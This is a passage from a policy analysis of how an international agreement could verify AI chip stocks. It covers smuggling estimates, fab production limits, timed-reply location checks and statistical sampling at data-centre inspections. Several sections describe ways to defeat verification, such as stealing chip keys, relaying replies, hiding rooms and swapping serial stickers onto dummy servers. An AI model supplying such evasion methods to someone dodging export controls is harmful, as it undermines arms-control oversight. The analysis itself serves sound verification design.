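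Epoch AI reached these figures using two sets of evidence. The first is about diversion, meaning how chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations that together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. It discounted this number for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on this last step. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If, for example, 150,000 of the documented H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 1.5 million, while 80% implies fewer than 190,000.

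The second set of evidence is about resale inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass sellers and arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion evidence.

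The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging but slightly weaker than it looks, because a few cases contribute to both sets of evidence. Averaging the estimates also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the range would be too narrow if both contained the same errors. Earlier estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's resale model is largely inspired by the think tank's, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the think tank's estimate to 2025 to get 452,000 H100-equivalents.

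*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also gives a figure of "over 450,000" for individual chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for the same two years. Those chips amount to more than 660,000 H100-equivalents because many are newer and faster than an H100.

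Public documents reveal far fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates. For its report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million within about six months. At $31,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 430 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are good evidence of the routes but give almost no indication of the volume.

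### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of documented diversions. The larger concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, but the prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. They say the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. If that is right, a visit to its premises should have exposed the scheme, even though the sales records looked normal.

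The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and it amounts to a small chip balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had located Megaspeed servers containing about 86,000:

$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000 \text{ chips unaccounted for}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that about 111,000 H100-equivalents are missing. Some could be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so the gap does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The case shows that a balance can reveal missing chips at a single company when somebody has both the import records and an on-site count. Under an agreement, the missing chips would appear as a gap in the importing country's declaration. If they were in China and China did not declare them, the Chinese balance would show no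 gap, because no record would place them there.

Sellers had warning signs about Megaspeed. Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

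Huang told the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no number. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. They would be reconstructing, years late, the register that an agreement would require from the start.

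Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said in his opening statement that Chinese developers have reportedly used advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip balance cannot detect this remote use, because the chips are in their recorded locations. Epoch AI excludes such use from its smuggling estimate.

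Smuggling is an imperfect test of a future agreement. The Chinese government has no duty to help enforce American export controls, whereas under an agreement it would have to register the chips that entered its territory. But a government that decided to cheat would have more money and better cover than private smugglers. Smuggling does show that records of first sales are not enough. In November 2026, the United States began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licences will improve records of who receives the chips, but tracking the chips afterwards requires repeated visits or electronic location checks.

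### When a state makes its own chips

Foreign sales records do not cover chips that a state makes for itself. The main case is China, where SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures processors for Huawei's Ascend series. Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the total for the five suppliers. Estimates of China's total share vary with the method. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. Its newer analysis of customs and production data suggests that about 10% of capacity since 2022 has ended up in China. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but inspectors would expect a very different declaration depending on which one they started with.

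Outsiders can put a ceiling on production by looking at what a fab needs. The number of finished AI chips, *N*, cannot exceed the supply of either working processors or memory:

$$N \leq \min\left(W n y,\; \frac{H}{m}\right).$$

Here *W* is the number of wafers, *n* the number of processors on each, and *y* the yield (the share of processors that work). *H* is the number of memory stacks available and *m* the number that each chip needs.

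Chipmaking equipment sets an upper limit on *W*. The most advanced chipmaking machines that China can still import are immersion lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on wafers and are made by the Dutch company ASML. An analyst who knows how many of these machines SMIC has, and how fast they work, can calculate the most wafers it could process. The number for AI chips will be much lower, since the same machines also make phone processors and other products. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban all exports of these machines to China. That would limit China's production but could also encourage it to build its own machines, which would leave no foreign sales records.

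The yield is harder to estimate from outside. Take a hypothetical fab that processes 5,000 wafers a month for AI chips, where each wafer holds 80 processors and each processor has a third of an H100's capacity. With a yield of 30%, the fab makes 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is close to Huawei's rate of shipments at the end of 2025. With a yield of 50%, it makes 800,000. An analyst who had the right number of wafers but the wrong yield could miss 320,000 H100-equivalents in one year.

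Memory offers a second check. If a state has 8 million memory stacks and each chip needs eight, it can finish only a million chips, however many processors it makes. The check works well when the memory comes from foreign companies that keep sales records. It is weaker when the state has old stockpiles or makes its own memory.

A state's stock may also include chips made for it abroad under false names. According to McGuire, the American rules of November 2026 restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. An estimate of what Chinese fabs can produce would not include any chips already made this way, but the foreign fabs' records might list them under the shell company's name.

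Adding up the chips in known data centres gives a minimum for China's total. One such site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A count of known sites will miss many chips, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as a lower bound. The gap between this minimum and the maximum estimated from factory equipment is wide enough that China could have a large undeclared stock.

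### Putting inspectors in the factories

Inspectors inside the factories could replace most of these estimates with counts. Under MIRI's draft, they would monitor production from the making of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, then track each chip until its owner installs it at a declared site. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, because a state would need it to set up a secret fab.

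Scher and colleagues draw on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors could watch the gates continuously and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Gate checks would be less effective at a chip plant, because a person can carry several AI chips in a bag and nobody can judge what a chip does from its appearance. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips inside the plant.

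The testing stage is probably the best place to begin, because it is where the manufacturer learns which processors work, and it is also an obvious place to cheat. If the hypothetical fab above had a yield of 33% but reported 30%, it could pass off 144,000 working processors a year as scrap, equivalent to 48,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to see the test results, retest a random sample of the rejects and watch the plant destroy the rest. They could then check that the number of working processors matched the number of finished chips and the memory used.

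Chipmakers would have good reason to resist inspections, because yields and production methods are among their most valuable secrets and inspectors might come from a country with competing firms. Automatic counters and sealed test records could limit what inspectors learn, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. Inspectors would also have to check some production of other chips, because a fab could make AI processors on a line declared for phone chips.

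Factory inspections would reveal nothing about chips made before the inspectors arrived. At present, those chips' share of the world's stock shrinks quickly. Epoch AI points out that production is growing so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips never wore out. But MIRI's draft agreement allows limits on annual production, and if the parties used them, the older chips would remain a large share of the total for much longer. Inspectors would then have to rely more on sales records and searches to find any that a state had not declared.

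## Tracking where chips are after they are sold

A buyer can resell a chip or ship it abroad within a week, and there are millions of chips, so repeatedly visiting every owner would be slow and expensive. Location verification uses technical means to check roughly where a chip is, and a computer can repeat the check every day. Researchers have designed it mostly to catch smugglers who evade American export controls. Inspectors could use the same methods to check a state's declaration, but a state trying to evade them would have far greater resources than a smuggler.

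### How a timed reply limits distance

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published an early study of chip location, Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It advised against relying on GPS, because satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Positions worked out from nearby phone masts or wifi routers are also easy to falsify, and the chip would usually need an extra antenna. Brass and Aarne preferred to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. No message can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

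This method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. The chip needs a private key, which is a secret number stored inside it. A matching public key lets anyone confirm that a signature came from that chip. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
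3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise, the owner could record a reply and play it back later from a computer close to the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the distance *d* to the chip is limited by

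$$d \leq \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

A round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s / 2 = 100 km away, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

One server can only place the chip inside a circle. A second server narrows the area, because the chip must be inside both circles. Suppose two servers are 150 km apart and each receives a reply in one millisecond. Each circle covers about 31,400 square kilometres, but the overlap covers only about 4,500. More servers can shrink the area further.

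The method is hard to fool because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Sanya, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds to travel from a Singapore server to a chip there and back. If the server gets a correctly signed reply in two milliseconds, the chip is not in China. A deliberate delay only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a very large circle, perhaps covering the whole globe, would be a reason to investigate.

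Radio signals in air travel at almost 300,000 km per second, so a cautious inspector would choose a higher *v* and allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. Many location services instead assume the slower speeds typical of internet traffic, which gives a smaller and more useful area. An opponent with a private fibre line that avoids the usual congestion could then make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS lists this as one way a technically advanced opponent could defeat the system.

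### Accuracy, servers and cost

| Method | Typical accuracy according to IAPS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake and often unavailable indoors |
| Phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks |
| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse, and needs many well-placed servers |

The accuracy reported in later work falls within the range for timed replies. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a location service for internet addresses that tolerates some dishonest servers, located targets to within 100 km over much of the area tested. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy for AI chips at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius is more than four times the size of Singapore. That accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip has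 left Malaysia for China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

Estimates of the number of servers also vary. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) reports a CSET range of 39 to 500. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. At that price, 39 servers would cost just under $1 million a year and 500 would cost $12.5 million, about the price of 400 H100s.

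Brass and Aarne were more optimistic in 2024, when they thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the price above, $1 million would pay for about ten servers for four years. A network that small would not locate chips accurately all over the world, but it might be enough to establish whether a chip was outside a prohibited country, which was the question that interested them most.

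CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is more cautious and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It compares several kinds of check, including inventory software and inspections in person, by video and by post, on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria.

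The same researchers then compared physical inspections with timed replies in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, Feldgoise told Tavenner. This is plausible, because a server can check one more chip at almost no cost, while inspectors must travel to each site. If 500 servers monitored five million chips, they would cost $2.50 per chip per year, plus software and staff. But the simulations are about helping American export officials find smuggled chips. They are weaker evidence of how well either method would work against a government that can attack the system itself, and nobody has yet compared the two in the field.

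Inspections can find a chip that is switched off or discover that a reply was forged, which timed replies cannot do. CSET therefore recommends combining a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors would decide where to go based on which chips fail the electronic check. CSET also recommends that a single organisation track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. A certified third party would run the servers, because a chipmaker that ran them would have to report its own customers.

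### How the check can fail

The most serious attack is theft of the private key. Anyone who has it can sign replies from an ordinary computer near the landmark server while the chip runs somewhere else. The server would receive a valid signature at the right time, so the check would pass. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is small and hard to remove without highly specialised tools. This should stop an ordinary reseller, but it is less likely to stop an owner who can spend months on the problem in a good laboratory.

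Some chips cannot reply because they are in a warehouse, broken, awaiting installation, or on a network with no internet connection. Suppose a state has a million registered chips, each equal to an H100, and 2% are silent for such innocent reasons. Inspectors would have 20,000 silent chips to explain. If the owner had secretly connected these chips, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's proposal would ban, in about 14 hours. Inspectors therefore have to investigate silent chips without assuming that each one is a violation.

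The check depends on a secure area of the chip, isolated from the rest of the machine, which R Street Institute notes some export-controlled chips lack. Adding the signing function through ordinary software is cheap but the least secure option. Building it into the hardware is the most secure, but would leave out every chip already sold. CSET recommends a compromise, changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

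It is uncertain how many existing chips could use such an update. According to Transformer, a demonstration of the method worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, using rented Google servers. However, Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's own location software supports signed identity reports only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which are both newer than the H100. The demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend the feature to more chips, but millions of older ones may need physical checks until it does.

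Finally, whoever checks a signature has to trust the company that issued the keys. A chipmaker could keep copies of them, or certify a chip that does not exist. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's signed reports prove a chip's identity and firmware, but not its location. The paper proposes a probe that recognises a chip by small differences in memory timing and locates it using network delays, without needing a manufacturer's key. Inspectors would no longer have to trust the manufacturer, but the location would still depend on the same delays and servers.

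### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips without a stored key, so that a thief would have none to copy. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips of the same model, and certain computations can measure them. Before a sale, the manufacturer would run these computations on each chip and record the results. Later, a landmark server would send the chip a new challenge, time the reply as before, and compare it with the record.

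In small-scale tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. This shows that the idea can work, but not that it would work for millions of chips. Even if a test of 100 chips produced no errors, by a standard statistical rule the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 mistakes among a million chips. Inspectors could repeat the measurement to reduce random errors, but this would not help if two chips were too similar to tell apart.

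Measuring a fingerprint may take longer than computing a signature, which is a short calculation. If the measuring time varies by one millisecond, the limit on distance varies by 100 km. Heat and age might also change a chip's behaviour. An opponent could try to build a computer model that predicts the right answers, so the challenge would have to be too hard to simulate in the time allowed. Designers would need to test these points on chips of different ages, with a skilled team trying to cheat.

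### From hidden trackers to Fleet Intelligence

American officials have already used a simpler method, secretly putting location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. A hidden tracker can reveal a smuggling route and provide evidence for a prosecution. But it follows the packaging or server rather than the chip, works best when the smuggler does not know to look for it, and is a poor way to monitor millions of chips over years of use.

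Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. The stated purpose was to let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres, but Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could also indicate which country the chips were in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

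Until recently, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

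The new rule seems meant for customers like Megaspeed, the Singapore company with tens of thousands of chips unaccounted for. But at the time of the announcement, the software covered only a little over 100,000 chips, about 3% of Nvidia's estimated sales in the financial year to January 2025 alone. The announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for a customer that refuses. The rule also applies only to cloud companies, and a dishonest one could call itself something else to avoid it.

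### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains.

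*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version accepts any of several "chip security mechanisms", including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and lets the Commerce Department choose, so it doesn't insist on timed replies. The rules would take effect within a year of enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them by moving chips.

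The text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Read literally, it would not cover chips that stay with their current owners, or any chips in the United States. An international agreement would have to cover both.

In early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in November that the chip bill was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Rehman expected the final text in December.

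American export rules also contain an earlier precedent. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes a type of authorisation that required companies to verify that their chips had stayed in the destination country. The rules named delay-based verification as one possible method.

### The dispute over feasibility and back doors

Supporters argue that better tracking would allow more exports. If officials cannot tell which buyers resell chips to China, they have to restrict whole countries or accept more smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill would let officials avoid this choice and let the Bureau of Industry and Security concentrate its limited resources on smuggling.

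The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

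Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than a private conversation, since a company would probably not impose a tool it thought could not work. It now looks wrong to call tracking "infeasible" for recent Nvidia chips with cooperative owners, though it is still fair to call it "untested" as a worldwide system whose users are trying to defeat it.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, also objects that an owner can easily route location signals through other computers. This is a serious problem for systems that rely on internet addresses, but much less so for signed and timed replies, because a relay without the key can only add delay. Hoefer has a stronger objection about remote use, which location checks miss just as a chip balance does. Honest companies would also bear much of the burden of false alarms.

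The critics' security argument is stronger against some designs than others. R Street Institute warns that giving the chip's secure area a new network connection could expose the data it is meant to protect, and that attackers could overload the landmark servers. Supporters reply that a server needs to receive only a signature, which reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. That is true of the intended design, but firmware that handles outside messages can contain mistakes, and a serious one could affect every chip that runs it. An independent review of the code and a separate device for the network connection would both help.

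Chinese officials are suspicious for a different reason. In mid-2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors, which would let an outsider secretly disable or enter them.

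Timed replies do not require a kill switch or geofencing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause limits what the law would demand, but it is not a technical guarantee about what a chip can do.

It also would not bind a later Congress. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate, and IAPS discusses the possibility of later using location data to disable chips that are in the wrong place. The regulator's claim about existing chips remains unproven, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that an American tracking system would later be used to control the chips. An agreement could reduce this worry by letting both sides inspect the firmware and by requiring that it contain no function that disables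 chips.

### When the declaring state is the opponent

A protection that makes smuggling unprofitable may not stop a state. Smugglers usually want to make a profit without attracting attention, but a government hiding an AI project may care little about the cost and can use its own laboratories, telecoms companies and intelligence services. If, for illustration, it could extract keys for $1,000 per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $100 million to compromise, or about 3% of the price of the chips. IAPS expected a chip registry combined with location checks to make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents.

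The state would also control much of the network. To locate chips accurately in the interior of a large country, the inspecting side needs servers there. If the nearest server it trusts is across a border 1,500 km away, even a perfect measurement can show only that the chips are within 1,500 km of that server. But a server inside the country depends on local power and cables, and the state might tamper with it. The inspecting side could put servers in its embassies or in sealed rooms at declared sites. If the state interfered only by slowing the replies, the chips would fail the check and the state would have to explain why.

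Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip has entered a prohibited country. Under an agreement, China could legally possess its declared chips, and inspectors would want to know whether they were at the declared sites. A timed reply accurate to 20 miles cannot distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one on the other side of the same city. Inspectors could still use timed replies to catch a state that showed them the same chips at sites in two distant provinces, because a chip cannot give fast replies from both at once.

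Keys are harder to trust when the chips are made in the country being inspected. If Huawei installed the keys in its Ascend chips, the Chinese government might obtain copies, so American inspectors would have little reason to trust them. Chinese inspectors would have the same doubts about Nvidia's keys. Inspectors from both sides could watch the keys being installed at the factory or, if fingerprinting proves reliable, record each chip's fingerprint there. Either approach would require the kind of access to chip plants that MIRI's draft proposes.

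An agreement would oblige the state to cooperate, an advantage that export officials lack. The state could promise to have each chip respond to a location check at least once a week, to announce repairs in advance, and to admit inspectors when too many chips stop responding. For a military site with no internet connection, inspectors could bring a landmark server with them, after checking that no cable linked the site's network to chips elsewhere. Location checks would then keep the register up to date between visits.

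Servers could check the location only of registered chips. A server needs a chip's public key or fingerprint to recognise its reply, and it would send no challenge to an unregistered chip. A state planning a secret cluster would therefore do best to use chips that left the factory before registration began, or chips from a factory that inspectors have never seen.

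## Inspecting a declared data centre and counting its chips

Inspectors on site can determine things that electronic checks leave uncertain, such as whether a chip that isn't responding is broken or gone. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips. Accountants, nuclear inspectors and export-control officers already do similar work, and their methods could serve as a model for these visits.

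### Checking the building and the racks

Inspectors would start with the building, because even a perfect count of the declared halls would miss a room that is not on the plans. IAEA inspectors similarly compare each nuclear facility with the design that the state submitted, and return later to look for alterations. Before a data centre visit, the state would hand over floor plans and diagrams of the power, cooling and network cables. Inspectors would measure the outside of the building and check that the rooms, corridors and walls add up to the same area.

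Suppose 300 square metres are missing. If each rack takes up 3 square metres, including the space around it, a hidden room of that size could hold 100 racks. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, that would be 3,200 H100s. They would draw almost 4 megawatts, so the room would need heavy cables and large cooling pipes. Inspectors should therefore also follow the cables and pipes from where they enter the building and check that each one ends at a place shown on the plans. Tracing them is easiest during construction, before walls and floors cover them.

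Inspectors next check the racks. A hall with 5,000 H100s would have 625 eight-chip servers in about 157 racks, and two inspectors could count the servers in a few hours. The chips are hidden under metal heat sinks inside the servers, so inspectors need to check a sample instead. Like an accountant checking a warehouse, they should look in the racks for chips picked from the register, to find out whether any are missing, and look in the register for servers picked from the racks, to find out whether any are undeclared. They would also have to open some of the servers that the operator describes as ordinary computers, since an undeclared AI server could be among them.

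### How many chips to check

If a fraction *p* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Setting *P* to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Missing chips if the state declared one million |
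|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | 100,000 |
| 1% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 100 |

For a large stock, the number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000. However, a missing 1% of a million chips is 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Inspectors would have to check about 170,000 chips to have the same chance of noticing that 16 were missing from a million. Sampling therefore suits a rule about thousands of chips much better than it suits MIRI's threshold.

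The formula also assumes that the state cannot predict or influence which chips are checked. To ensure this, the two sides could choose the chips together. Each would pick a secret number, give the other side the number's fingerprint (made with the hash function that a sealed declaration would use), and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers would determine which serial numbers to check, and neither side could control it. All chips would have to stay in place until the inspectors had finished, because the state might otherwise bring in replacements from another site.

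Travel is a bigger problem. Three hundred chips drawn from a whole country's register could be at dozens of sites, so inspectors would prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each, but this is a weaker test. If a state had taken all the missing chips from one of 100 equal sites, inspectors who visited ten sites would have only a 10% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they checked.

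The same thing can happen inside a single hall. A state would probably remove whole servers rather than individual chips. Inspectors could save time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, 304 chips in total, but if 1% of the servers were gone, they would find a gap only about 32% of the time. They would need to look for about 300 servers, though they could test just one chip in each.

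A sample of 300 chips would probably reveal a loss of 1% or more, but a clean result does not show that every chip is present. A single mismatch between the register and the chips does not prove cheating, because technicians replace failed chips and may forget to update the register. If the register is wrong about 0.5% of the chips for such reasons, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one error. The operator would need repair records to explain it, and inspectors could then take a larger sample to see whether mismatches were more common than expected from those records.

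### Testing the sampled chips

The Supermicro smuggling case suggests that reading serial numbers is not enough. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants sent the real servers to China, then set out thousands of non-working physical replicas to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance staff.

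Some of the same dummies were later in a warehouse, ready for an inspection by the US Commerce Department that Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Prosecutors say that one defendant and a broker prepared by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. These were allegations when the charges were announced in March 2026, but they describe a simple trick that any inspection would have to guard against.

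A short test would expose a dummy of this kind. Inspectors would first unplug the network cables, so that a more sophisticated fake could not relay their requests to a real chip elsewhere and return its answers. They would then switch on the server, read the chip's serial number electronically and have the chip sign a new random number with its private key. Finally, they would run a standard calculation and compare its speed and power consumption with those expected of that chip model.

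If each test took ten minutes, 300 tests would take 50 hours, or about three working days for two teams. Three thousand would take the same teams more than six weeks. The tests could also disrupt the operator's work, because chips in a large training run work in step and removing one server can stop the run. The operator could keep spare servers ready to take over, which would be better than letting it choose when the tests take place.

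At the end, inspectors would seal the servers they had tested and write a report with the serial numbers, the test results, the seal numbers and the operator's explanation for any gap. Both sides would sign it. The cover of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows an American and a Soviet team chief signing an inspection report in May 1991, after the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles. A joint signature makes it harder for either side to dispute later what the inspectors counted, even if the two sides do not agree about everything.

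### Keeping the count accurate between visits

A count can be out of date by the next morning, because one lorry can carry away hundreds of chips. If routine visits are too infrequent to detect such removals, Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the chips with cameras and control what crosses the site's perimeter.

A seal is a numbered tag or wire that shows damage if someone opens what it closes. It does not stop anyone from taking a chip, so it only helps if the state expects consequences for a broken seal. Repairs make seals awkward. If 5% of the chips at a 5,000-chip site failed each year, technicians would have to open a server about five times a week. Inspectors could allow this if the technicians worked in front of a camera, kept the failed chip in a locked store and closed the server with a new seal from a numbered supply. At the next visit, the inspectors would compare the seals,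 the recordings and the repair log.

An operator could show a camera an old recording or cut its power, so each camera should sign its images electronically and have a battery. If the footage still had a gap, inspectors should recount the chips using a larger sample than usual.

Engineers have yet to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart describe one version that would surround the AI chip and a small secure processor, and would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that mass-producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. Workers would need physical access to every chip, so the first count would have to happen before the enclosures were fitted.

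### Resident inspectors and the missile plants

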